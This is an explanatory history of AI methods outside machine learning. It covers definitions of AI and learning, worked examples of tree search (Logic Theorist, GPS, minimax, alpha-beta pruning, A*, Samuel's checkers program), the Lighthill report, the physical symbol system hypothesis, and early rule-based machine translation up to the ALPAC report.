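# AI research outside machine learning: tree search, logic programming and rule-based language processing

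## What separates machine learning from the rest of artificial intelligence

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that tries to make machines do things that require intelligence when people do them. Machine learning is the part of that field in which programs improve at a task through data or experience. Many people now use the two names interchangeably, but most AI programs in the field's first few decades did not learn. They searched through possible moves in a game, derived conclusions from statements in logic, or analyzed sentences using hand-written grammars.

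### A field wider than learning

The term "artificial intelligence" goes back to *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955), which suggested that ten people spend two months of 1956 working together at Dartmouth College. The group would work from the conjecture that "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" can be described so precisely that a machine can simulate it. The conjecture names learning but also covers every other feature of intelligence.

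The proposal lists seven topics: automatic computers, the use of language, "neuron nets", the size of a calculation, self-improvement, abstraction, and the role of randomness in creativity. Some are recognisably about learning. Under neuron nets, McCarthy and colleagues asked how to arrange a set of hypothetical nerve cells so that they form concepts, and Minsky had already built a machine that simulated learning in such a net. The entry on language, by contrast, is based on the speculation that much of human thought consists of manipulating words by rules of reasoning. The entry on calculation starts from problems in which a machine can check whether a proposed answer is right. Trying every possible answer in order would solve such a problem, but far too slowly, so the group wanted a theory of how efficient a calculation is.

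There is still no agreement on what the name "artificial intelligence" covers. *Artificial Intelligence*, a 2020 article by Emmert-Streib, Yli-Harja and Dehmer on misconceptions about the field, attributes this to the lack of a generally accepted definition of "intelligence". Most definitions of AI therefore describe its goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that the standard textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, sorts definitions by whether the goal is to think or to act, and whether success is measured against human performance or ideal rationality. Learning takes up one of the textbook's seven parts. Other parts cover looking ahead in games, reasoning from stated knowledge, handling uncertainty and communicating.

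In 1983 the computer scientist Elaine Rich defined AI less rigidly, as the study of how to make computers do things that people currently do better. Verdicchio, in *Marking the lines of Artificial Intelligence*, praises this definition for letting the scope of AI change over time. Once computers outdo people at a task, the methods they used become ordinary software and the field moves on to other tasks.

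All of these definitions describe artificial intelligence by its goal, while machine learning is defined by its method, so the two terms cannot be synonyms, whatever one thinks intelligence is.

### Mitchell's definition

The most quoted definition of machine learning comes from Tom Mitchell's textbook *Machine Learning* (1997). Under this definition, a program learns if its score on a performance measure P, at a class of tasks T, improves as it gets more experience E.

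The task is a kind of job, including cases the program has not encountered. In Mitchell's example of checkers, the task is to play games in general, so a program that replays one stored victory has not improved at it. The performance measure is a number for how well the program does the job, such as the share of games won. The choice of measure matters because a change that helps on one can hurt on another. For example, a mail filter that catches more junk may also throw away more letters from friends. Experience is whatever the program processes in order to improve, such as practice games against itself or a file of examples that people have marked with the right answers.

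The definition of machine learning does not specify a mechanism. It covers neural networks (models made of many simple connected units, with adjustable connection strengths), but also a game-playing program that only stores positions it has already analysed and uses the time saved to look further ahead. A faster computer may also improve a program's play, but this is not learning because the improvement does not come from experience.

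Most current systems learn in a separate phase called training, in which a procedure uses data to set a model's adjustable numbers. People then use the finished model on new cases. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) treats this division as characteristic of machine learning. It is typical, but Mitchell's definition does not require it, and a program can keep adjusting itself while it works.

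### The sentence credited to Arthur Samuel

Courses and reference works often define machine learning as the field that gives computers the ability to learn "without being explicitly programmed". They credit this definition to Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer who wrote a checkers program that improved with play. They usually cite his 1959 paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, but the phrase does not appear in it.

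The misattribution is still easy to find. The website Fermat's Library, which hosts a copy of the paper for readers to annotate, puts the definition in quotation marks as Samuel's own, beside the text of the paper, which does not contain it. Another version circulates as a question. In a 2004 tutorial, Koza, a computer scientist known for genetic programming, asked how computers can learn to solve problems without explicit programming, and more cautiously described the wording as "attributed to" Samuel.

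Samuel's actual claim is more modest. In the introduction, Samuel writes that programmers have to spell out every method of solution in exact detail, which is slow and expensive, because learning is not well understood. Programming computers to learn from experience should eventually "eliminate the need for much of this detailed programming effort", though not all of it. Samuel then contrasts two routes to machine learning. One would train a randomly connected network by reward and punishment and might lead to general-purpose learning machines. The other, which Samuel took, builds a program to learn particular things and "requires reprogramming for each new application".

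An appendix gives approximate sizes for the parts of Samuel's checkers program, which add up to about 6,800 instructions. Only 650 of them belong to the routine that learned by generalising from play. Samuel supplied the rules of the game, a sense of which direction counted as winning, and a list of features of a board position that might matter. The machine worked out how much weight each feature deserved, and whether it counted for or against a player. So the popular phrase is misleading about more than its origin, because people explicitly program a learning system and leave certain quantities to be set from data.

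### One task, two programs

Spam filtering shows how small the open part can be. Take a filter that looks at only two words. It counts how often "free" occurs in a message, subtracts the number of times "meeting" occurs, and files the message as spam if the result is above zero. In symbols, with x₁ and x₂ for the two counts,

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1.

A person who writes this rule by hand chooses the two words, the formula, the cut-off at zero and the two weights, and the machine only counts and does the arithmetic.

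Suppose the person instead leaves the weights w₁ and w₂ at zero and provides four labeled messages. The first is spam and contains "free" twice. The second is genuine and contains "free" and "meeting" once each. The third is spam with one "free", and the fourth is genuine with one "meeting". The person also writes a correction procedure that adds a message's word counts to the weights if the filter misses a spam message, subtracts them if it flags a genuine one, and otherwise changes nothing.

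- The first message scores 0, so the filter misses it. The weights become 2 and 0.
- The second scores 2, a false alarm. Subtracting its counts gives 1 and −1.
- The third scores 1 and the fourth −1, both correct. A second pass over the first two messages gives scores of 2 and 0, also correct, so nothing changes any more.

The resulting filter has the same numbers as the hand-written one, so someone who saw only the finished program could not tell how it was made. The second case is machine learning because its two weights came from the examples. In Mitchell's terms, the task T is sorting mail, the experience E is the labelled messages, and the performance measure P is the share of mail sorted correctly, which a careful tester would measure on messages not used in training.

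In the second program, a person still chooses the labels, the words to count, the form of the score, the cut-off, the correction procedure and when to stop. Real filters count every word in the training mail, so nobody has to guess in advance which ones matter. Large neural networks go further and form their own features from raw text or pixels. The labels still depend on human judgement, and if people carelessly mark newsletters as spam, the filter will learn to discard them.

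A hand-written spam filter and a trained one also differ in upkeep. When spammers start to write "fr3e", the author of the hand-written rule has to notice the new spelling and edit the rule. The owner of a trained filter that counts every word needs newly labelled mail and has to run the same training procedure again.

A hand-written filter improves with experience if its author revises it every week in response to complaints. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, defined learning as "any process by which a system improves performance from experience", which Eaton's university course *Introduction to Machine Learning* presents alongside Mitchell's definition. If the "system" includes the author, the weekly revisions count as learning under Simon's definition. Mitchell's definition concerns only the program, which would not change on its own. Most disputes over whether software "really"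 learns are about what counts as part of the system.

### Three questions that do not move together

AI programs differ in whether they learn, whether their representations are symbolic, and whether they use probability. These are three separate questions, but people often combine them when they contrast "old" AI, which followed logical rules, with "new" AI, which learns statistically.

A representation is symbolic when it consists of explicit units that a person can read, such as rules, logical statements or positions in a search. According to Darius and colleagues, the advantage is that these units have a formally defined meaning, so one can generally explain how a conclusion follows from them. In the alternative, which they call sub-symbolic, information is stored in numbers whose individual meaning is unclear, and one piece of information may be spread over many numbers. A program uses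 probability when it assigns degrees of likelihood to things and calculates with them. Either kind of representation can be used with or without probability.

| Learns? | Symbolic? | Uses probability? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | No | An if-then rule, which a person typed in, that blocks mail from listed addresses |
| No | Yes | Yes | A chart linking diseases to symptoms, with probabilities that a doctor estimated |
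| Yes | Yes | No | A program that tries out if-then rules until one fits every labelled message |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The disease chart again, with probabilities that a program counted from patient records |
| No | No | No | A robot turtle of the late 1940s, steered by a small neural net that its builder wired in advance |
| No | No | Yes | A hand-wired net of the same sort whose units fire at random, at rates the builder chose |
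| Yes | No | No | A network that corrects its weights after each misread digit and outputs only its best guess |
| Yes | No | Yes | A large language model, which gives a probability to every possible next word |

The disease chart is a simple Bayesian network. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes such networks as symbolic but separates them from logic, so "symbolic" is a broader term than "logical". Being symbolic is also a matter of degree. In the two-word spam filter, each weight belongs to a word that anyone can read, but with 50,000 words the sum behind a single verdict is hard for a person to follow.

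According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, neural networks could in principle carry out any computation, yet people use them almost exclusively for learning. The practical reason is that nobody can set millions of connection strengths by hand. Rules are easy to write down, so people have written most symbolic programs themselves. Programs can also extract readable rules from examples, and the older literature describes many that did, although these habits make it natural to equate "symbolic" with "hand-written" and "neural" with "learned".

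Even careful writers blur the distinction between machine learning and the rest of AI. Emmert-Streib and colleagues pick neural networks as characteristic of AI and support vector machines, a method for sorting items into classes, as characteristic of machine learning. Both methods learn from data, so both are machine learning under Mitchell's definition. In the same article, they say that AI methods are learning algorithms that adjust parameters, although their own list of core AI methods includes expert systems, which apply if-then rules taken from human specialists.

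In December 2025, Darius and colleagues at the Fraunhofer research institute for communication systems in Berlin wrote that AI is "almost exclusively equated with machine learning". They attribute this to the data and computing power that the internet made available, to the advances in image, speech and game-playing systems of the 2010s, and to the public attention that language models and image generators drew after 2020. They themselves divide AI into knowledge-based AI, machine learning, and hybrids of the two.

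Equating AI with machine learning narrows the field differently from Rich's definition. Rich's definition excludes a route planner that searches a map because the planner already finds better routes than people do. If AI means machine learning, the planner is excluded because it does not learn, and it would be excluded even if people still found better routes.

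## Tree search, 1950 to the 1970s

Tree search, one of the oldest methods in artificial intelligence and one that route planners use, breaks a task into steps and explores possible sequences of steps until one reaches the goal. Researchers in the 1950s applied it to chess and to proofs in logic. Because the number of possible sequences grows too quickly for any computer to explore them all, much of the work over the next twenty years went into choosing which ones to leave out.

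### States, moves and goals

To set up a search, a programmer describes the problem in terms of states, moves and a goal. A state completely describes the situation at one moment, such as the position of every piece on a chessboard. A move turns one state into another. A goal is a test that a state passes or fails, such as checkmate or arrival in the right town.

Each move from the starting state leads to a new state, which has moves of its own. These states can be drawn as a tree, with the starting state as its root and the states where the program stops looking as its leaves. If every state allows b moves, where b is the branching factor, the tree has bᵈ leaves after d steps. With a branching factor of three, there are 59,049 sequences of ten steps and about 3.5 billion sequences of twenty. This exponential growth is called the combinatorial explosion.

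A heuristic is a rule of thumb or an estimate used to decide which branches a search should try first or skip. Heuristics can save an enormous amount of work, but many come with no guarantee, and a program that skips a branch may miss the only one that leads to the goal.

### The Logic Theorist

Herbert Simon, Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw began the Logic Theorist in 1955 at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California. *Executable Archaeology* (Moews and Shrager, 2026) reports that the three had been working on a chess program. They turned to geometry that October and soon switched to logic, which did not require simulating diagrams and eyesight. Some historians regard the Logic Theorist as the first AI program.

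It proved theorems from chapter 2 of *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from a few axioms of logic. The chapter deals with elementary statements built from "not" (~), "or" (∨) and "implies" (→ in modern notation). The states of the search are statements that still need a proof. The program starts from the theorem and works backwards, using three methods:

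- Substitution looks for an axiom or earlier theorem that turns into the wanted statement when other expressions replace its variables.
- Detachment looks for a known theorem of the form "p → q", where q is the wanted statement. The program then has to prove p.
- Chaining applies when the wanted statement is itself an implication, p → r. The program looks for a known theorem p → q, and then has to prove q → r. It can also start from the other end.

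Theorem 2.01, (p → ~p) → ~p, can be proved by substitution alone. Replacing p with ~p in the axiom (p ∨ p) → p gives (~p ∨ ~p) → ~p. *Principia* defines "p → q" as "~p ∨ q", so ~p ∨ ~p is another way of writing p → ~p, which completes the proof.

Theorem 2.08, p → p, can be proved by chaining an earlier theorem, p → (p ∨ p), with the axiom (p ∨ p) → p.

Newell, Shaw and Simon compared the Logic Theorist's procedure with what they called the British Museum algorithm, which starts from the axioms and lists every possible proof, shortest first, until it reaches the wanted theorem. It would eventually find any provable theorem, but the list grows so fast that it would reach few of them in practice. The Logic Theorist considers only steps that bear on the statement it is trying to prove.

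Simon's wife, his children and some graduate students acted out the first version, each playing one component of the program. A machine version produced its first proof in August 1956 on RAND's JOHNNIAC computer, and in the 1957 experiments it proved 38 of the chapter's first 52 theorems. For each theorem it could use all the earlier ones, including those it had failed to prove. It also found a shorter proof than Whitehead and Russell's for theorem 2.85, which comes later in the chapter.

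Nobody had run the 1956 code on a machine until Moews transcribed it, repaired it and wrote an interpreter for it. Moews and Shrager report that the repaired program proves 40 of the same 52 theorems. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because the 1957 paper did not state its time and memory limits, and the 2026 run stopped generating subproblems after 50 attempts at substitution. Still, the program, which has about 300 instructions, performs roughly as its inventors reported. One repair fixed a routine that looped forever because it kept replacing a variable with an expression containing that variable. The 1956 program could report whether it had found a proof but could not print it.

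Both versions fail to prove theorem 2.13, p ∨ ~~~p, and the program's inventors had explained why it could not be proved this way. A 1963 teaching version prints a proof only because of a programming error. Its chaining rule accepts any connective where it should accept only "implies". The faulty rule happens to give a correct result for "or", but would give wrong results for "if and only if".

### Means-ends analysis

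Newell, Shaw and Simon, who invented the Logic Theorist, also wanted to explain how people solve problems. *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (1958) proposed that such a theory should predict how well a person does on a given task, which processes the person uses, and what else happens along the way. A program could serve as the theory. The group therefore studied people working on logic problems, and noticed that they often compared a statement with the one they wanted and then looked for a rule that would remove the difference. This became the central method of the General Problem Solver (GPS), which the group presented in 1959.

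Means-ends analysis, as they called it, goes as follows:

1. Compare the current state with the goal and pick out a difference.
2. Look up an operator, GPS's name for a move, that reduces this kind of difference.
3. If the operator fits the current state, apply it and return to step 1.
4. If it does not fit, set up a new goal of reaching a state where it does, and begin at step 1 for that goal.

A traveller in a London flat who wants to get to Rome has a long way to go, and flying would cover most of it. Flying requires being at an airport, so getting to one becomes the new goal. The airport is close enough to reach by train.

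Newell and Simon published a trace of GPS working on the problem of turning the logic expression R · (~P → Q) into (Q ∨ P) · R, where the dot means "and".

- R is on the wrong side, and a rule allows the two sides of an "and" to change places. This gives (~P → Q) · R.
- The bracket contains an "implies" where the goal has an "or". A rule turns A → B into ~A ∨ B, and two negations cancel, which gives (P ∨ Q) · R.
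- P and Q are in the wrong order. Swapping them gives (Q ∨ P) · R.

About a dozen rules were available, and many could apply to more than one part of the expression, so a blind search would have had many branches to explore even on such a short problem. GPS considered only rules connected with a difference it had found, and dropped any subgoal that seemed no easier than the goal it came from.

The General Problem Solver (GPS) was general in that its method was separate from the subject matter. A 1969 book by Ernst and Newell reported its performance on eleven kinds of task, including integration, the Tower of Hanoi and the missionaries and cannibals river-crossing puzzle. For every task, a person had to write down the states, the operators, the differences and a table of which operators reduced which differences. GPS learned none of this, and the person could put most of the insight into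 a problem into the table. Its method, means-ends analysis, also has trouble when the solution leads away from the goal for a while. In a sliding-tile puzzle, for example, the player often has to move a correctly placed tile out of the way.

### Chess and the minimax rule

In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) worked out how to search a tree in which an opponent chooses half of the moves. Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, picked chess because its moves and goal are sharply defined and because people generally think that playing well requires thought. If a machine played well, they would have to either admit that thinking can be mechanised or define thinking more narrowly.

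Perfect play is possible in principle. A program would follow every line to the end of the game and work backwards to find which first move forces the best result. Shannon estimated about 30 legal moves in a typical position, hence roughly 1,000 ways for White and Black to make one move each, and about 10¹²⁰ ways to play a game of 40 moves. At a millionth of a second per line, the first move would take more than 10⁹⁰ years. (The arithmetic actually gives about 10¹⁰⁶.)

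The program therefore has to stop early and estimate how good the leaves are. Shannon's example of an evaluation function works out a total for each side and subtracts Black's total from White's:

total = 200K + 9Q + 5R + 3(B + N) + P − 0.5(D + S + I) + 0.1M

The letters K, Q, R, B, N and P count a side's kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. D, S and I count doubled, backward and isolated pawns, which are weaknesses, and M is the number of legal moves. If White has an extra knight, two fewer pawns, one more isolated pawn and four more legal moves, the score is 3 − 2 − 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9, a slight advantage. The king's weight of 200 makes checkmate outweigh everything else. Shannon called the smaller coefficients rough estimates.

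Minimax is the rule for choosing a move from such scores. The player to move wants the highest score and assumes that the opponent will reply so as to make it as low as possible. Each move is therefore worth the minimum over the replies, and the player picks the move with the largest minimum. Suppose there are three possible moves, A, B and C, with three replies to each:

| Move | Scores after the three replies | Minimum | Scores that alpha-beta examines |
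|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 7, 6 | 5 | 5, 7, 6 |
| B | 3, 9, 4 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 6, 2, 8 | 2 | 6, 2 |

Minimax picks move A, which is worth 5. Move B could lead to a 9, but only if the opponent blunders. On deeper trees, the program works from the leaves back to the root, alternately taking minima and maxima.

### Alpha-beta pruning

The last column of the table shows a shortcut. After looking at A, the player is sure of at least 5. The first reply to B gives 3, so B is worth at most 3 and the program can skip the other two replies. The first reply to C gives 6, which doesn't rule C out, but the second gives 2, which does. The program finds the same move as full minimax after examining six of the nine leaves. Alpha-beta pruning applies this reasoning throughout the tree. It keeps two bounds, alpha for the score the player is already sure of and beta for the score to which the opponent can already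 hold the player, and abandons a position once its score can no longer affect the result.

In lecture slides, Reinefeld credits John McCarthy with first noticing, in 1956, that a tree search can skip some branches. Newell, Shaw and Simon used a form of this pruning in their 1958 chess program, and Brudno published the first thorough treatment of the technique in 1963.

The saving depends on the order in which the program looks at moves. If it takes C first, then B, then A, each move turns out better than the one before, nothing rules anything out early, and the program examines all nine leaves. For a tree with W moves at every position and a depth of D half-moves (a half-move is a turn by one player), Marsland (1986), in *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning*, gives the fewest leaves that alpha-beta can examine as

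W^⌈D/2⌉ + W^⌊D/2⌋ − 1

where ⌈ ⌉ rounds up and ⌊ ⌋ rounds down. For the small tree this is 3 + 3 − 1 = 5, which the program would reach if it looked first at the reply to C that scores 2. The exponent halves because one good reply is enough to refute a bad move. At about every second level the program needs to look at only one branch.

Marsland puts the average number of moves in a chess position at about 35, slightly above Shannon's figure. The leaves then grow as follows:

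| Half-moves ahead | Leaves under full minimax | Leaves with alpha-beta and perfect ordering |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | 69 |
| 4 | 1,500,625 | 2,449 |
| 6 | about 1.84 billion | 85,749 |
| 8 | about 2.25 trillion | about 3 million |

A computer that scores a million positions a second would need 26 days to search every line eight half-moves deep, but only three seconds with perfect move ordering. No program has perfect ordering, because that would require knowing the best move before searching. Programmers approximated it with heuristics, such as trying captures first or trying a move that had just refuted a similar line. Later programs searched trees at most 50 per cent larger than the smallest possible.

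Alpha-beta reduces the effective branching factor from 35 to about 6, the square root of 35, but the search still grows exponentially. To look much deeper, a program has to leave out moves that might matter. Shannon called a search of all moves to a fixed depth type A, and doubted that it would play well. Searching three moves for each side would take more than 16 minutes even at a microsecond per position, and the search might stop after White captured a queen but before Black recaptured. A type B program would follow checks and captures until the position was quiet, and ignore moves that looked pointless. Human masters are far more selective still. When the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked one to think aloud, the master considered 44 positions before choosing a move.

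The quiet-position rule became standard, but skipping unpromising moves proved risky because a move that looks bad, such as leaving a piece where the opponent can take it, is sometimes the winning one. Marsland therefore advised programmers in 1986 to avoid the cruder forms of such pruning. Searching to a fixed depth causes another problem, known as the horizon effect. If a program can delay the loss of its queen beyond the search depth by giving up a series of pawns, it scores the position as though the queen were safe.

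### A* and the shortest route

Finding a route brings back the single player, but now the cost of the path counts as well as the arrival. Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael of the Stanford Research Institute published the standard method in 1968 in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths*. It came out of work on Shakey, a mobile robot that had to plan its own way around a set of rooms. Its name is A*, pronounced "A star", and it gives every place n that the search has reached a score

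f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the cost of the cheapest route found so far from the start to n, and h(n) is an estimate of the cost still to come. A* repeatedly picks the place with the lowest f, adds the places next to it to its list, and stops when the place it picks is the goal.

Suppose roads lead from the start to three towns, and the estimate h is the straight-line distance to the goal.

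| Town | Road from the start, g | Straight line to the goal, h | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashby | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Barton | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Corley | 3 | 11 | 14 |

Ashby has the lowest score, so A* explores it first. The road from Ashby to the goal winds and is 8 long, so the goal goes on the list at a cost of 12. Barton still has a lower score, 10, so A* explores it next. The road from Barton to the goal is 4 long, which brings the total to 10. The goal now has the lowest score on the list, and A* returns the route through Barton. It never explores Corley, which lies in the wrong direction. Edsger Dijkstra's older method of 1959, which amounts to setting every h to zero, would have explored Corley first because it is the nearest town.

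The route A* finds is certain to be the shortest as long as h never exceeds the true remaining distance. In a later correction to their paper, Hart and colleagues state this condition as h being a lower bound. To see why this works, suppose A* were about to stop with a route of length 12 when a route of length 10 existed. Some place on the shorter route would still be waiting on the list. Its g would be the true distance to it and its h at most the true distance remaining, so its f could not exceed 10. A* always takes the place with the lowest f, so it would pick that place before accepting the route of length 12.

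Straight-line distance meets the condition because no road is shorter than a straight line. If the estimate for Barton had been 7, when the true distance is 4, its score would have been 13, and A* would have stopped with the longer route through Ashby. The heuristics in GPS carried no such guarantee. Even with the guarantee, A* may have to explore almost everything if the estimate is weak, and on large problems the list of waiting places can fill the computer's memory.

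### A checkers program that searched and learned

Shannon wrote that the chief weakness of a chess machine was that it "will not learn by mistakes". Its play improved only if someone improved the program. He suggested a second program that would change the coefficients of the evaluation function based on the results of games, but considered the known ways of doing this impractical.

Samuel's checkers program made the idea work within a decade. It chose moves much as Shannon had described, by looking a few half-moves ahead, scoring the leaves with a weighted sum of features, and applying minimax. Samuel added a way to correct the weights during play. He also seems to have introduced "ply", the usual word for a half-move.

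The program used search results to correct its evaluation function. Suppose the function gives the current position a score of 4, but looking several half-moves ahead and applying minimax gives 7. The 7 is probably more accurate because it takes account of what happens next, which suggests the direct score was too low. The program recorded which features tended to have the same sign as these errors and raised their weights. It lowered the weights of features that tended to have the opposite sign, sometimes making them negative. Over many positions, the direct score came to resemble the result of a deeper search, so later searches that used the improved scores in effect looked further ahead.

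Samuel's checkers program practiced against a copy of itself whose weights stayed fixed during each game. If the learning side won, the copy took over its weights. If the learning side lost repeatedly, the program set its largest weight to zero to move it away from a bad combination. It used 16 features at a time from a list of 38 and replaced those that proved uninformative. Samuel held the weight for having more pieces constant, because otherwise both sides could have drifted toward a scoring system unrelated to winning.

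Samuel reported that the program could learn to play better than the person who wrote it in 8 to 10 hours of machine play. In a 1967 follow-up, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, he added full alpha-beta pruning and a new way of combining features, but acknowledged that the program still could not outplay checkers masters.

This program is both a search program and a learning program. It searches through moves with ordinary tree search, using rules that a person wrote. Its weights improve with experience, so it also meets Mitchell's definition of machine learning.

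### The Lighthill report

In the early 1970s the Science Research Council, which funded university science in Britain, asked James Lighthill to assess AI. Lighthill was a Cambridge mathematician known for work on fluid dynamics. *Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey* appeared in 1973 and sorted the field into three parts. Lighthill approved of advanced automation, which had practical aims, and of computer models of the brain, which served biology and psychology. The third part was a bridge between these two and included robots and general problem-solving programs. Lighthill judged that it had failed to deliver what its proponents had promised.

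Lighthill blamed the combinatorial explosion above all. As a program's store of knowledge grows, the number of ways to combine the items grows far faster, so methods that succeed in a small artificial world break down in a larger one. Lighthill thought heuristics did not remove the difficulty, because they worked only to the extent that people built their own knowledge into them. In chess, for example, the best programs played like a good English club player after some 25 years of effort, and much of their skill came from the human knowledge in their evaluation functions.

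The council printed the survey with responses, and the BBC televised a debate in which Lighthill faced McCarthy, the psychologist Richard Gregory, and Donald Michie, who led machine intelligence research at Edinburgh. Michie could cite Freddy, the Edinburgh robot, which used a camera to find the parts of a wooden toy in a heap and then assembled the toy. In a review published the following year, McCarthy objected mainly that the three categories left out AI as its own researchers understood it, as the study of problem-solving and goal-seeking in their own right, wherever they occur. The psychologist Stuart Sutherland made a similar argument in a response printed with the survey.

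Lighthill was largely right about scale, and these replies defended the purpose of the field better than they answered him on that point. Researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the start but had not eliminated it. Shannon had calculated it for chess in 1950, and the Dartmouth proposal had called for a theory of how to avoid trying every answer. Even perfect alpha-beta pruning only reduces the number of leaves examined to about its square root, and a general method such as GPS depended on someone supplying a good table for each new subject.

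The claim that heuristics can only hold what people put into them was weaker, since Samuel's program had found useful weights that Samuel did not know. The verdict on chess also became outdated. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) traces search with an evaluation function from the earliest chess programs to Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997. In chess, the search grew by a factor of about six per half-move, which was slow enough that faster computers and better pruning kept increasing its depth.

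### The physical symbol system hypothesis

Two years after Lighthill's survey, Newell and Simon received the Turing Award, computer science's best-known prize, and used their lecture to state the theory behind their work. *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* defines a physical symbol system as a machine that holds symbols as physical patterns, combines them into expressions, and has processes that create, change, copy and destroy those expressions. In a chess program, the symbols stand for pieces, the expressions stand for positions, and the processes carry out legal moves. Newell and Simon hypothesized that such a system has the "necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action".

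"Sufficient" means that a large enough symbol system, suitably organised, can show general intelligence. "Necessary" means that anything with general intelligence, people included, will turn out on examination to be a symbol system. Newell and Simon presented both as claims that evidence could overturn. Their evidence for sufficiency was programs such as the Logic Theorist and GPS. For necessity they relied on psychological experiments in which people working on puzzles and logic problems also went step by step, tried the most promising option, and backed up at dead ends.

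Newell and Simon's companion hypothesis was that symbol systems solve problems by generating expressions and modifying them until one meets the conditions for a solution. They argued that, because the number of possibilities grows exponentially, intelligence consists largely in using knowledge to keep the search small. They thus accepted the combinatorial explosion as the central problem of AI, whereas Lighthill had taken it as a reason to doubt the field's prospects.

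The evidence for both claims came from a narrow range of tasks. Logic and chess are already divided into symbols and legal moves, but recognising a face is not, and a theory that fits people solving puzzles may not fit them doing other things. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus similarly objected that experts mostly rely on unconscious skill, which explicit rules do not capture. The hypothesis also depends on what counts as a symbol. David Touretzky and Dean Pomerleau pointed out in 1994 that if any pattern of bits counts, every computer is a symbol system and the sufficiency claim becomes almost trivial. If symbols must stand for things that a person can identify, the hypothesis rules out intelligence in a network whose knowledge lies in millions of unlabelled numbers.

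A symbol system can learn its expressions instead of having a person write them, so the hypothesis does not depend on the success of hand-written AI. Neural networks that solve hard problems are evidence against the necessity claim, unless one treats the words that a language model reads and writes as its symbols. They do not affect the sufficiency claim.

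## Language processing with hand-written rules, 1954 to the 1980s

Rule-based language processing handles text with grammars, dictionaries and patterns that people write by hand. Most work on computers and language took this form from the early 1950s until the late 1980s. A sentence already consists of symbols in a fixed order, but the meaning of a word, unlike the moves of a chess piece, depends on the words around it, the subject and what the speaker takes for granted.

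### The Georgetown-IBM demonstration

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian typed Russian sentences in Latin letters, and a computer printed English translations. The system had six rules and a dictionary of 250 items, counting word stems and endings separately. The New York Times reported the demonstration on its front page the next day. Hutchins (2004), in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*, traces the project to Léon Dostert of Georgetown University, who went to the first conference on machine translation in 1952 as a sceptic and came back convinced that the field needed a practical demonstration.

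Every dictionary entry listed one or two English translations and some code numbers. One number identified the rule to apply to that entry, and the others were clues for rules that applied to its neighbours. For example, the computer split the Russian word *ugla*, "of the angle", into the stem *ugl-*, with the translations "coal" and "angle", and the ending *-a*, with the translations "of" and a blank.

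- The stem called up a rule that checks the next entry for the clue 221 or 222. The ending *-a* carried 222, which selects the second translation, "angle". The ending *-ya* would have selected "coal".
- The ending called up a rule that checks the entry before it for the clue 23. The stem did not carry that clue. In such cases the rule selects the first translation, "of", and swaps the two entries, which gives "of angle".

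The system did not identify nouns, verbs or sentence structure. It could work without this analysis because the Georgetown linguists chose the sentences and the rules together. Most of the sixty or so sentences dealt with organic chemistry and reused a few patterns. For example, one was about obtaining iron from ore and another about obtaining copper from ore. About twenty dealt with other subjects, such as penal law and a sergeant's court martial, and newspapers mostly quoted these. The full set included no negatives, questions or subordinate clauses.

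Paul Garvin, the linguist who designed the rules, explains in *The Georgetown-IBM Experiment of 1954* (1967) that a rule could check only the item immediately to the left or right and choose between at most two translations. Where the right choice needed a rule that the system lacked, he put the translation that suited the test sentence into the dictionary. Hutchins concludes that a bigger dictionary would have let the system translate more chemistry sentences of the same patterns, but that the entries for the other subjects served only the demonstration.

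Dostert told reporters that machine translation in important fields might be achieved within five years, perhaps three. Chemical & Engineering News (1954) printed his estimate that translating scientific literature in general might take as many as a hundred rules. When government money arrived in 1956, the Georgetown researchers studied the coding of the 1954 system for a few months and then abandoned it.

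### The ALPAC report

The Department of Defense, the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Science Foundation paid for most of the American work that followed. In 1964 the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories, to advise the three agencies. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) put the government's spending over ten years at about $20 million. It concluded that nobody had yet translated general scientific text by machine without human editing, and that there was no immediate prospect of it.

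Part of the evidence came from a test in which people read Russian physics papers in three kinds of English version. With raw machine output, readers were 10 per cent less accurate and 21 per cent slower than with a human translation, and their comprehension was 29 per cent lower. After human editing, the gaps shrank to 3, 11 and 13 per cent. With editing, the Air Force's machine translations cost $36 per 1,000 Russian words, while outside contractors charged $33 for translating by hand. There was also no shortage of translators, since the US Employment Service had about 500 looking for work and no requests for a full-time one.

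ALPAC also printed sentences from the 1954 Georgetown demonstration next to passages that four newer systems had produced from an article on space biology. The older sentences are easier to read. One of the newer systems printed every translation its dictionary listed for a word, so it rendered the planet Earth as "earth/land/soil". Hutchins rejects this comparison because the Georgetown team had fitted its dictionary to its sentences, while the later systems had to translate an ordinary article.

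The committee recommended that agencies support computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, as a science without expecting it to improve translation. It also recommended funding practical help for human translators. In a West German experiment, translators with ordinary reference books needed on average 66 per cent more time than translators with a computer-made glossary for the text, and the glossary also cut errors by a third. In practice the report did more to end funding than to redirect it. Hutchins (1996) points out that most of the funded research on language processing at the time was on full-scale translation, so a verdict against translation affected nearly the whole field.

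### ELIZA

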